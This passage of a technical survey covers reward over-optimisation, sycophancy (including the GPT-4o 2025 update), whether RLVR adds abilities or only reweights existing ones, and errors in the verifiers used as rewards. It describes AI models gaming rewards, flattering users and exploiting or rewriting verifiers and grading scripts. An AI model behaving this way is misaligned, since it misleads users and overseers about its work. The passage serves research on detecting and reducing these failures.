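| Diffusion-KTO | No | No | No | Approximated from denoising steps |
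| DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO and its variants | No | No | Yes | Yes, for the denoising steps |
| Neighbor GRPO | No | No | Yes | Replaced by distances between paths |
| Reward-weighted regression, rejection fine-tuning | No | No | Only for repeated rounds | No |
| DiffusionNFT, AWM, DiffusionART | No | No | Yes | No |
| FlowCPO | No | Not required by the loss, but used in the tests | No | No |

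## Over-optimisation of learned preference rewards

All the training methods described so far raise the measured reward, which helps people only to the extent that the reward reflects what they want. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that fail to achieve the intended aim or work against it. When rewards are learned from human preferences, reward hacking often takes the form of over-optimisation, in which the model improves at first, then gets worse while the measured reward keeps rising.

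### When a reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Call the measured reward the proxy and the intended one the true reward, and let J be the average reward that a policy earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

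A developer who moves from π to π′ sees progress, but the model has become worse.

Suppose a robot should clean three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it is hackable, because switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning just the attic raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

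The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't, but generative models choose outputs at random, which makes unhackable proxies much rarer. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and proxy rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, so the proxy ranks them correctly. A policy that gives the best answer 70% of the time and the worst 30% of the time earns 0.7 on both rewards. Switching to a policy that always gives the middle answer raises the proxy reward to 0.8 but lowers the true reward to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all such random policies are possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

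By this standard almost every learned reward is hackable, but training may never reach the policies that make the reward hackable. The researchers themselves call the definition arguably too strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser one from Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference model. Such a proxy is hackable if maximising it produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference model. This is closer to a developer's practical concern, which is whether training has made the model worse.

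### Three sources of failure

A learned reward can fail in three ways, as answer length shows. First, people may choose long answers because they look thorough, even when a short one would serve them better. Second, people may judge well, but the reward model may learn to rely on length because longer answers in its data were usually better. Third, length may predict quality in the data but stop doing so when the policy writes answers far longer than any the data contains.

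*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) explains how ordinary prediction errors differ from failures on unfamiliar outputs. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent random error, both normally distributed, and the true reward has a variance of 1 and the error 0.25. When outputs are selected by proxy score, the true reward rises on average by 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the rise in the proxy, so more selection still helps. Independent error of this kind does not make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues suspect that such falls come mainly from outputs unlike the reward model's training data. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of RLHF, note that a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail, because optimisation concentrates on the outputs that the model overrates most.

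### The 2022 experiment

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take many labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

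They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's parameters. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score R follows

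Best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

PPO: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the size of the reward model and its data. A larger b means worse over-optimisation. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n reaches its highest gain of 1 at d = 2 and is back to zero at d = 4. In general, best-of-n's gain falls to zero at twice the distance of its peak, and PPO's at 2.7 times the distance of its own peak. Once the gain drops below zero, the answers score lower under the gold model than those of the original policy.

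Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it at n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave higher peak gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, though its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

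In this experiment, the gold model's scores are correct by definition, so the curves measure the harm from errors in the proxy but not any harm from people approving of the wrong thing.

### What later work confirms and revises

The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits methods like DPO when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold scores. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

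Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the early rise and add a limit that depends on the amount of preference data. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL divergence allowed and M the number of comparisons, then

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

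where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, quadrupling it doubles the possible gain. Once K passes the other term, moving further from the reference model can't raise the ceiling. More data raises it slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds only 37%.

They tested the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to four billion parameters. The square root of log M fitted the peak gains well, though log M did about as well for the smallest proxy. They haven't tested the formula with human labels or by training a policy. The formula also gives a ceiling that levels off, so it doesn't explain why the gold score later falls.

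*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) challenges another finding from Gao and colleagues, who had weak evidence that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well. The paper tested judges that compare two stories, some reasoning first and others answering immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the immediate judges reached higher peak ratings from a gold evaluator.

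In one setting with a four-billion-parameter judge and policy, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a gold Elo rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. The policy trained with the immediate judge peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge were trained with different algorithms, so this doesn't show that reasoning is harmful. The gold evaluator also answers without reasoning, which may favour judges that do the same, and a follow-up with another evaluator was inconclusive. Even so, accuracy on a fixed test set is an unreliable guide to how well a judge will work as a reward.

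### Flattery

Sycophancy, in which a model endorses a user's false claims or praises poor work, is the main example of people approving of the wrong thing. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) studied the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. As a policy was trained against this preference model, the policy increasingly matched its feedback on a text to the user's opinion of the text, and it repeated the user's mistakes more often. The preference model was trained on both human and AI judgements, so human judgements may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy.

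In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, each of which labels a single output. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the ratings may not have been the only cause.

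OpenAI's automatic tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but the company relied on the favourable results. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, and the user trial drew partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings as the new reward, so it was unlikely to expose flattery that users enjoyed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

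### How training amplifies a small preference

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how optimisation turns a bias in the labels into a change in behaviour. Suppose a user states something false, and 55% of the time people prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects the error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing answer then gets a reward 0.2 higher. If the reference model agrees 30% of the time and β is 0.1, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or 7.4, and agrees 76% of the time. If people instead preferred the correction 55% of the time, the policy would agree only 5% of the time. The increase is smaller in percentage points when the reference model almost never agrees, so a rate of 1% would rise to 7%.

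The average reward can favour correction even when people prefer agreement in most pairs, because the strength of preference also matters. This happens, for example, if people choose agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth.

Shapira and colleagues measured the bias in real reward models by adding a user's mistaken belief or challenge to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

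In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the bias in three sets of human preferences. They used a language model to grade how much each answer validated the user's claim. The table gives percentages of comparisons.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more validating | Equal | Preferred answer less validating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
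| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | 1.5 |

Some of this preference is reasonable, because users are often right. But on false moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the answer they like, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which asks people in five countries and aims to capture diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people don't generally prefer flattery, and that its appeal depends on the claim, the annotators and the instructions. However, Shapira and colleagues show that even a weak preference can have a large effect after optimisation. A model trained on a dataset full of correct claims might also learn that agreement itself earns reward.

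Sycophancy has other causes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a model can acquire it from the teacher model that supplies its preference data, even when the data seem neutral. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a matching user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points without any further training.

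### Length and style

Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for length when training with methods like DPO didn't reduce over-optimisation and might even make it worse. Smaller models and models kept closer to the reference model relied more on length.

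Image rewards have similar biases. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards. Training with the human-preference score HPS led to vivid, over-saturated pictures and lowered measures of how well they matched the prompt. Training with an object detector led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects and lowered measures of how good the pictures looked. Every reward also led to distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs.

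### Loss of variety

Image models often lose variety when they train on a preference score. Clark and colleagues' DRaFT models produced nearly identical pictures after too much training on an aesthetic score. The black-box method Flow-GRPO similarly reduced variety when used with a preference reward and no KL penalty. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that models trained on preference rewards settle into recurring styles, colours and templates.

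A model can lose variety even if the reward model makes no mistakes. Suppose it draws a prompt in two styles equally often, and people rate them 6.0 and 5.9. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.02, the optimal policy uses the first style 99.3% of the time, and without the penalty it always does. Scoring images one at a time doesn't reward variety, so a more accurate reward model wouldn't solve the problem.

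### Is black-box training safer?

Some researchers expect black-box methods to hack rewards less. They argue that the reward gradient shows which changes would exploit the reward model, and that black-box methods never compute it. Feng and colleagues write that backpropagation is prone to over-optimisation, while online reinforcement learning preserves diversity and limits the problem. Hong and colleagues trace the idea to an earlier paper on reinforcement learning for diffusion models, where it appeared as a hypothesis.

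Gradients can reveal directions that exploit the reward model. A small change to thousands of pixels may raise the score without improving the picture, and random sampling would rarely find that exact combination. Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, point out that backpropagation follows such directions exactly in every sample.

But as Tighkhorshid and colleagues acknowledge, the likelihood-ratio estimator has the same average gradient as backpropagation through the same random sampler. Its extra noise may delay the discovery of subtle faults in the reward, but more samples reduce that noise. A method doesn't need the reward's gradient to find faults that already appear in some samples, such as excessive length or bright colours.

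The experimental results are mixed. *ReDiF* provides the most direct evidence for the safety argument. It trained fast image generators to imitate slow ones, using either policy gradients or backpropagation, with the same rewards and training budget. Each reward used pretrained image encoders to measure how similar the fast generator's images were to the slow one's. The table gives FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

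| Original model | Reward | Backpropagation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM, trained on ImageNet | One encoder | 21.7 | 18.8 |
| EDM, trained on ImageNet | Four encoders | 19.8 | 18.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One encoder | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Four encoders | 29.6 | 26.4 |

The policy gradient did better in every comparison, but the methods differed in more than their use of the reward gradient. The backpropagation runs also used a deterministic sampler and passed gradients through only part of the denoising chain. Results on variety were less consistent. Tighkhorshid and colleagues call reward hacking the central limitation of their black-box method, because its reward keeps rising after image quality stops improving.

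Other results count against the argument. PPO and best-of-n sampling use only reward values, and both over-optimised in the 2022 experiment. Hong and colleagues' black-box training exploited every reward they tried. In Shen and colleagues' comparison on FLUX.1-dev, the black-box method DanceGRPO reached almost the same preference score as two gradient methods and lowered the share of images rated excellent by about as much.

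That comparison is especially useful because the scores were close. Gradient methods usually raise the reward faster, so after the same number of updates a black-box method may look safer only because it has optimised less. Black-box training may avoid some subtle exploits, but the evidence doesn't justify relying on it for protection.

### What the remedies cost

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, so it restricts real improvements along with harmful changes. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, it worked like early stopping, because the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, though this may depend on the training settings. The penalty seemed more useful in Flow-GRPO, where it prevented most of the damage to image quality at the same GenEval score but made training take longer. The two results may be compatible, because Gao and colleagues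 also found that the penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at the same KL divergence.

The formula from Aouad and colleagues suggests letting the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This is hard to apply exactly because p is a theoretical quantity that developers can't easily measure.

Early stopping saves computation, but the training reward doesn't indicate when to stop. Tighkhorshid and colleagues used FID on held-out data to decide how long to train. For open-ended text, a developer would need fresh human judgements or another evaluator, which may have its own faults. Stopping also ends training on every prompt at once, including those where the model is still improving.

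Ensembles combine several reward models, so scoring each output takes more compute. They help when the models make different mistakes. Earlier studies cited by Aouad and colleagues found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, but Hong and colleagues found only a partial benefit from combining HPS with an object detector. Neither of these models detects distortions well. In Hong and colleagues' test on pairs of images, one visibly distorted and one clean, HPS scored the clean image higher only 53% of the time.

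To address the shared weakness, they added another reward. They used about 200 example images to write a prompt that helps a vision-language model recognise distortions, and with this prompt the model favoured the clean image in 80% of pairs. Adding this reward to HPS training raised a realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered an aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

Refreshing the reward model means collecting new labels on the policy's latest outputs and training on them, which brings unfamiliar outputs back into the data. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that each of k reward models guides the policy over an equal part of the distance d. The PPO formula then becomes

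R = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

At the distance where the gain from a single reward model would peak, four rounds would give 2.4 times that gain. This prediction is idealised, and the researchers expected it to fail when the rounds became too short. Each round also needs new human labels.

None of these remedies corrects bias in the annotators' judgements. An ensemble trained on labels that reward flattery will also reward it, and new labels from the same people will repeat the bias. Comparing annotators with each other may not help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that shared working conditions can bias them all in the same way, so high agreement does not guarantee good judgement.

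Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators and reweighting the data so that pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correcting. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the policy as little as possible, but they haven't tested it in training. The penalty requires a program that can detect such agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit that program too.

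Reducing sycophancy can also make a model less useful. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that deferring to a user is part of a broader ability to revise answers given new information, so suppressing it may make models less responsive to context in general. A model that never defers to users would ignore them even when they are right. OpenAI chose to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

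## Whether the training adds abilities or reweights existing ones

Even when the reward is accurate, a higher score doesn't make clear what the model has gained. Researchers debate this mainly for language models trained with RLVR. Some argue that training only reweights existing abilities, raising the probability of correct answers that the starting model could already give. Others argue that training can add abilities, so that the model gives correct answers that the starting model could not reach in practice.

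A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, but a solution that turns up once in a trillion attempts is practically out of reach, unlike one that turns up once in 20. Any test of whether training adds abilities or reweights existing ones therefore has to fix a number of attempts.

### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

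Suppose a test has two problems, and the starting model solves each of them 5% of the time. After training, it solves one problem 60% of the time and never solves the other. The model's pass@1 (ordinary accuracy) has risen from 5% to 30%, but its pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%. If training had added abilities, pass@256 should have risen.

Generating exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, instead generate n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate for the problem is

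pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. This averages over every possible choice of k answers.

Pass@k has limits as a measure of ability. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Programs that must pass many tests are much harder to guess. A model can also fail because its answers are cut off or badly formatted, and training that fixes this will look like it added a new ability. Finally, pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user with 256 different answers may be unable to tell which one is right.

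### The theoretical case for reweighting

The best policy for the KL-penalised objective reweights the reference model's probabilities by exp(r / β), so for two outputs A and B to the same prompt

π_opt(A) / π_opt(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) · exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

If A and B have the same reward, the last factor is 1, so their odds don't change. Suppose β is 0.5 and the verifier accepts one wrong answer along with the correct one. Each accepted answer's probability is then multiplied by exp(2), or 7.39, before rescaling.

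| Output | Reference probability | Reward | After multiplying | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.30 | 1 | 2.22 | 0.62 |
| Accepted wrong answer | 0.10 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Everything else | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

Both accepted answers are now about twice as likely, and the ratio between them is still 3:1. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes RLVR at this optimum as a filter that changes the total probability of the accepted outputs but not how that total is divided among them.

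Reweighting can still change a model's outputs substantially. With β = 0.1, a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for everything else raises that answer's probability from 0.1% to 96%. The starting model would have had only a 23% chance of producing it at least once in 256 attempts.

Reaching the exact optimum also can't lower pass@k, because it raises the probability of every correct answer the starting model could give. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, concludes that falls in pass@k must come from the way real training differs from this ideal.

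| What the result assumes | What happens in practice |
|---|---|
| A KL penalty against a fixed reference model | Many developers weaken the penalty, drop it or update the reference model |
| Training that reaches the exact optimum | A limited number of gradient steps, based on sampled answers |
| Separate control over the probabilities for each prompt | All prompts share the same parameters |
| Some reference probability for every output | True, but the rarest outputs never appear in the samples |

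Gradient steps change the odds even without sampling noise. Li, Pandey and Chen show that if each answer has its own parameter and there is no KL penalty, the logarithm of the ratio between two accepted answers grows in proportion to

(p_A − p_B) · (1 − V)

where V is the total probability of accepted answers. In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the ratio starts to rise above 3:1. The more common accepted answer gains on the rarer one, even though both earn the same reward.

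A hard prompt's rewards give GRPO no learning signal when none of the answers sampled for that prompt is correct. Updates from other prompts still change the shared parameters, and Zhou argues that these updates can make a rare correct answer even rarer before training has ever rewarded it. Sharing parameters also affects which accepted wrong answers spread from one prompt to another.

### What happened at 256 attempts and beyond

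Yue and colleagues compared starting models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they mainly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On AIME 2024, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its starting model solved those 19 and four more.

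Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the answers to 25 GSM8K problems that the starting model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
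| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, accuracy had more than doubled and pass@256 had barely changed. Three of the six algorithms tested, including PPO, matched or slightly beat the starting model's pass@256 at that stage. Pass@256 fell clearly only later, when further training added little accuracy. The final accuracy of 28.3% was far below 69.1%, so the training hadn't come close to making every reachable solution reliable.

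By contrast, a model trained to imitate long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat its starting model at every k, which suggests that models can learn new methods from a stronger model's examples.

### Longer training, harder problems and newer models

These results come from fairly small models and short training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, 23 times as many as in the table. *Scaling Up RL*, a 2025 paper on prolonged training, reports large gains for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, including 15.7% on mathematics and 25.9% on the science test GPQA Diamond. But those are pass@1 gains, which we would expect under either claim.

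Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models, some of them newer, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Ordinary RLVR lowered the average pass@256 by only 0.5 points, but its effect varied widely between models. Pass@256 rose from 42% to 57% for Qwen3-8B and fell from 49% to 34% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. So ordinary RLVR doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

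Their own method raised the average by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, it used 256 attempts per problem to find those at the limit of the model's ability, trained the model on teacher-written solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved.

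This shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves, but the teacher's solutions may have supplied the new methods. Some of the starting scores also look too low. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 problems on the first attempt, probably because many of its answers were cut off or badly formatted. Some of the gains on the 226 problems may therefore come from complete, properly formatted answers rather than better reasoning.

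*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers evidence from training without a teacher model. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, on newly generated arithmetic problems with correct rewards. The trained model beat the starting model's best result from 16 attempts, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not. The starting model might still have found the solutions with more than 16 attempts.

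In small open models trained for a few hundred steps, most of the gain from ordinary RLVR appears to come from reweighting existing abilities. There is far too little evidence to say the same of the largest training runs.

### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly strengthens what a model can already do, even a poor reward might help. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replacing the correct reward with worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

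| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the starting model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But the effect depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models mostly failed to improve or got worse with random or wrong rewards. Many RLVR papers had tested new rewards mainly on Qwen models, where a large gain might have little to do with the proposed reward.

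### Habits, clipping or memorised answers?

One explanation is that training makes a model use a method that already worked well more often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving a problem, although it cannot run the code and has to predict the output. Before training, 65% of its answers included code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. After training with random rewards, about 95% of its answers included code.

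Telling the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without training, but the same instruction lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models. The habit of using code probably explains only part of the gain from random rewards. If answers with and without code had kept their original accuracies, the shift to using code in 95% of answers would have added about 10 points, roughly half of that gain.

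Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the clipping in GRPO. Random advantages average to zero, so without clipping the updates would favour no direction on average. Clipping stops an update from raising a token's probability further once it has grown by 20%. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach that limit, while a rare token reaches it after a tiny absolute increase. Clipping therefore favours what the model already tends to write. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, although results varied widely and some runs improved by chance.

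The evidence from other groups is mixed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipping took effect in at most 0.2% of cases and argues that this is too little to explain the gains. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports significant gains without clipping, but it rewarded format and length, which carry more information than random rewards.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) puts more weight on the starting model and the prompt. Two versions of a model changed by different amounts after training on identical answers with identical random rewards. The paper suggests some random updates happen to reinforce useful behaviour that the prompt already brings out.

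Another explanation is contamination, where the test problems were in the model's original training data. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which models were given the first part of MATH-500 questions and had to complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions correctly, and a Llama model completed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with meaningless rewards makes Qwen models retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

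Results on newly generated arithmetic problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?* support this view. Only correct rewards steadily improved performance. Random and wrong rewards gave unstable or marginal gains, and rewarding the opposite of correctness made performance collapse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, Shao and colleagues likewise found that rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

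But contamination may not explain everything. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't have done just by recalling stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also argues that random rewards can help on uncontaminated tests.

Weak baselines may make the gains look larger than they are. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat its starting model when the starting model is given a few examples in the prompt.

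The causes can combine, since training could strengthen a habit that also helps the model recall test answers. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues recommend testing new methods on several model families and including a control run with meaningless rewards.

### The cost of narrower answers

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. For the next token, it is −Σ p · log p. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. RLVR usually lowers entropy, and researchers call a severe drop "entropy collapse". On one set of competition problems, Yue and colleagues measured an entropy of about 0.47 for a model before training and 0.22 after.

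Concentrating on one answer helps when that answer is right, but it hurts on hard problems, where a checker could have picked out a rare correct solution from many attempts. It can also hold back further training because, as *LaDi-RL* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains, less varied answers give the algorithm less to explore.

Making the trained model's outputs more random doesn't recover all the solutions it lost. Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature, which flattens its token probabilities, until its entropy matched the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. Training with a small KL penalty gave similar accuracy to training without one, but a much lower pass@128. Generating 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 improved pass@k a little but took more computation.

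Zhou tried to protect performance on hard problems by applying GRPO only to prompts that the starting model solves at least once in eight attempts. On the rest, the method only penalises movement away from the starting model. It averaged 29.0% on pass@1 and 73.0% on pass@256, compared with 25.1% and 68.3% for ordinary GRPO. However, the scores for the starting model and the first GRPO run are identical to figures that Yue and colleagues had already published, so the comparison needs an independent repeat.

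Kang and colleagues try to vary the whole line of reasoning instead of single words. In their system, a diffusion model generates a compressed plan and a language model turns it into text. After reinforcement learning, the system had a higher pass@k than the base model, but part of the improvement came from earlier training on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

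## Errors in verifiers and how models exploit them

Many developers expect rule-checked rewards to resist hacking, because flattery and confident prose have no effect on a program that compares two numbers. If the rule is correct, a policy can earn the reward only by doing the task, and the verifiers developers use for mathematics and code are supposed to be close to correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey that presents RLVR as effectively free of reward hacking, on the grounds that a policy can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

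A rule-based verifier can be exploited even though it cannot be flattered. It can respond to irrelevant features, such as a keyword or a number in the wrong place, and a policy that can edit files may be able to rewrite the verifier's program. A rule that accepts exactly the outputs people want leaves nothing to exploit, but even a proof checker does not meet that standard when the formal statement is wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that reported 4,833 problems in five formal-proof benchmarks, including statements that anything would satisfy and statements that are impossible to prove.

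### How accurate are deployed verifiers?

Gupta and Joshi collected error measurements from 58 studies. The table gives some of their figures for verifiers that apply rules or run tests.

| Verifier | What the audits found |
|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checkers, mathematics | At least 99% of accepted answers were right, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of right answers on average |
| The same kind of checker, general science | Accepted only 35% to 58% of right answers |
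| Original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems | About 15% of accepted programs failed a larger set of tests |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs | For 28.5% of sampled tasks, an attacker found a known wrong repair that passed |
| Scripts that grade tool use by agents | 13 frontier models exploited them in 0% to 22.3% of cases |

Answer checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, though they can reject a correct one. Test suites for code are more of a problem in that they let some wrong programs pass.

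A developer can't predict from these rates alone how much harm training will do, because that also depends on whether the errors are random or persistent. A random error is equally likely on any answer and may not recur the next time the policy gives that answer. A persistent error recurs whenever an answer has a certain property, so the policy can learn to produce answers with that property.

### Random errors mostly slow training

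Suppose the verifier accepts right answers with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and wrong ones with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). If a policy is right with probability a, its expected reward is

a · TPR + (1 − a) · FPR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · a

If a verifier gives a reward of 1 to 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, and 0 to the rest, a policy with an accuracy of 0.4 has an expected reward of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.48. If its accuracy rises to 0.5, its expected reward rises to 0.55. The verifier's errors shrink the difference in reward between good and bad policies, but the more accurate policy still has the higher expected reward.

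Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. They call the difference TPR − FPR by its statistical name, Youden's index, or J. The average group-relative advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If p is the probability of a wrong answer and η the learning rate, then in their simplified model

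rate of change of p = −η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

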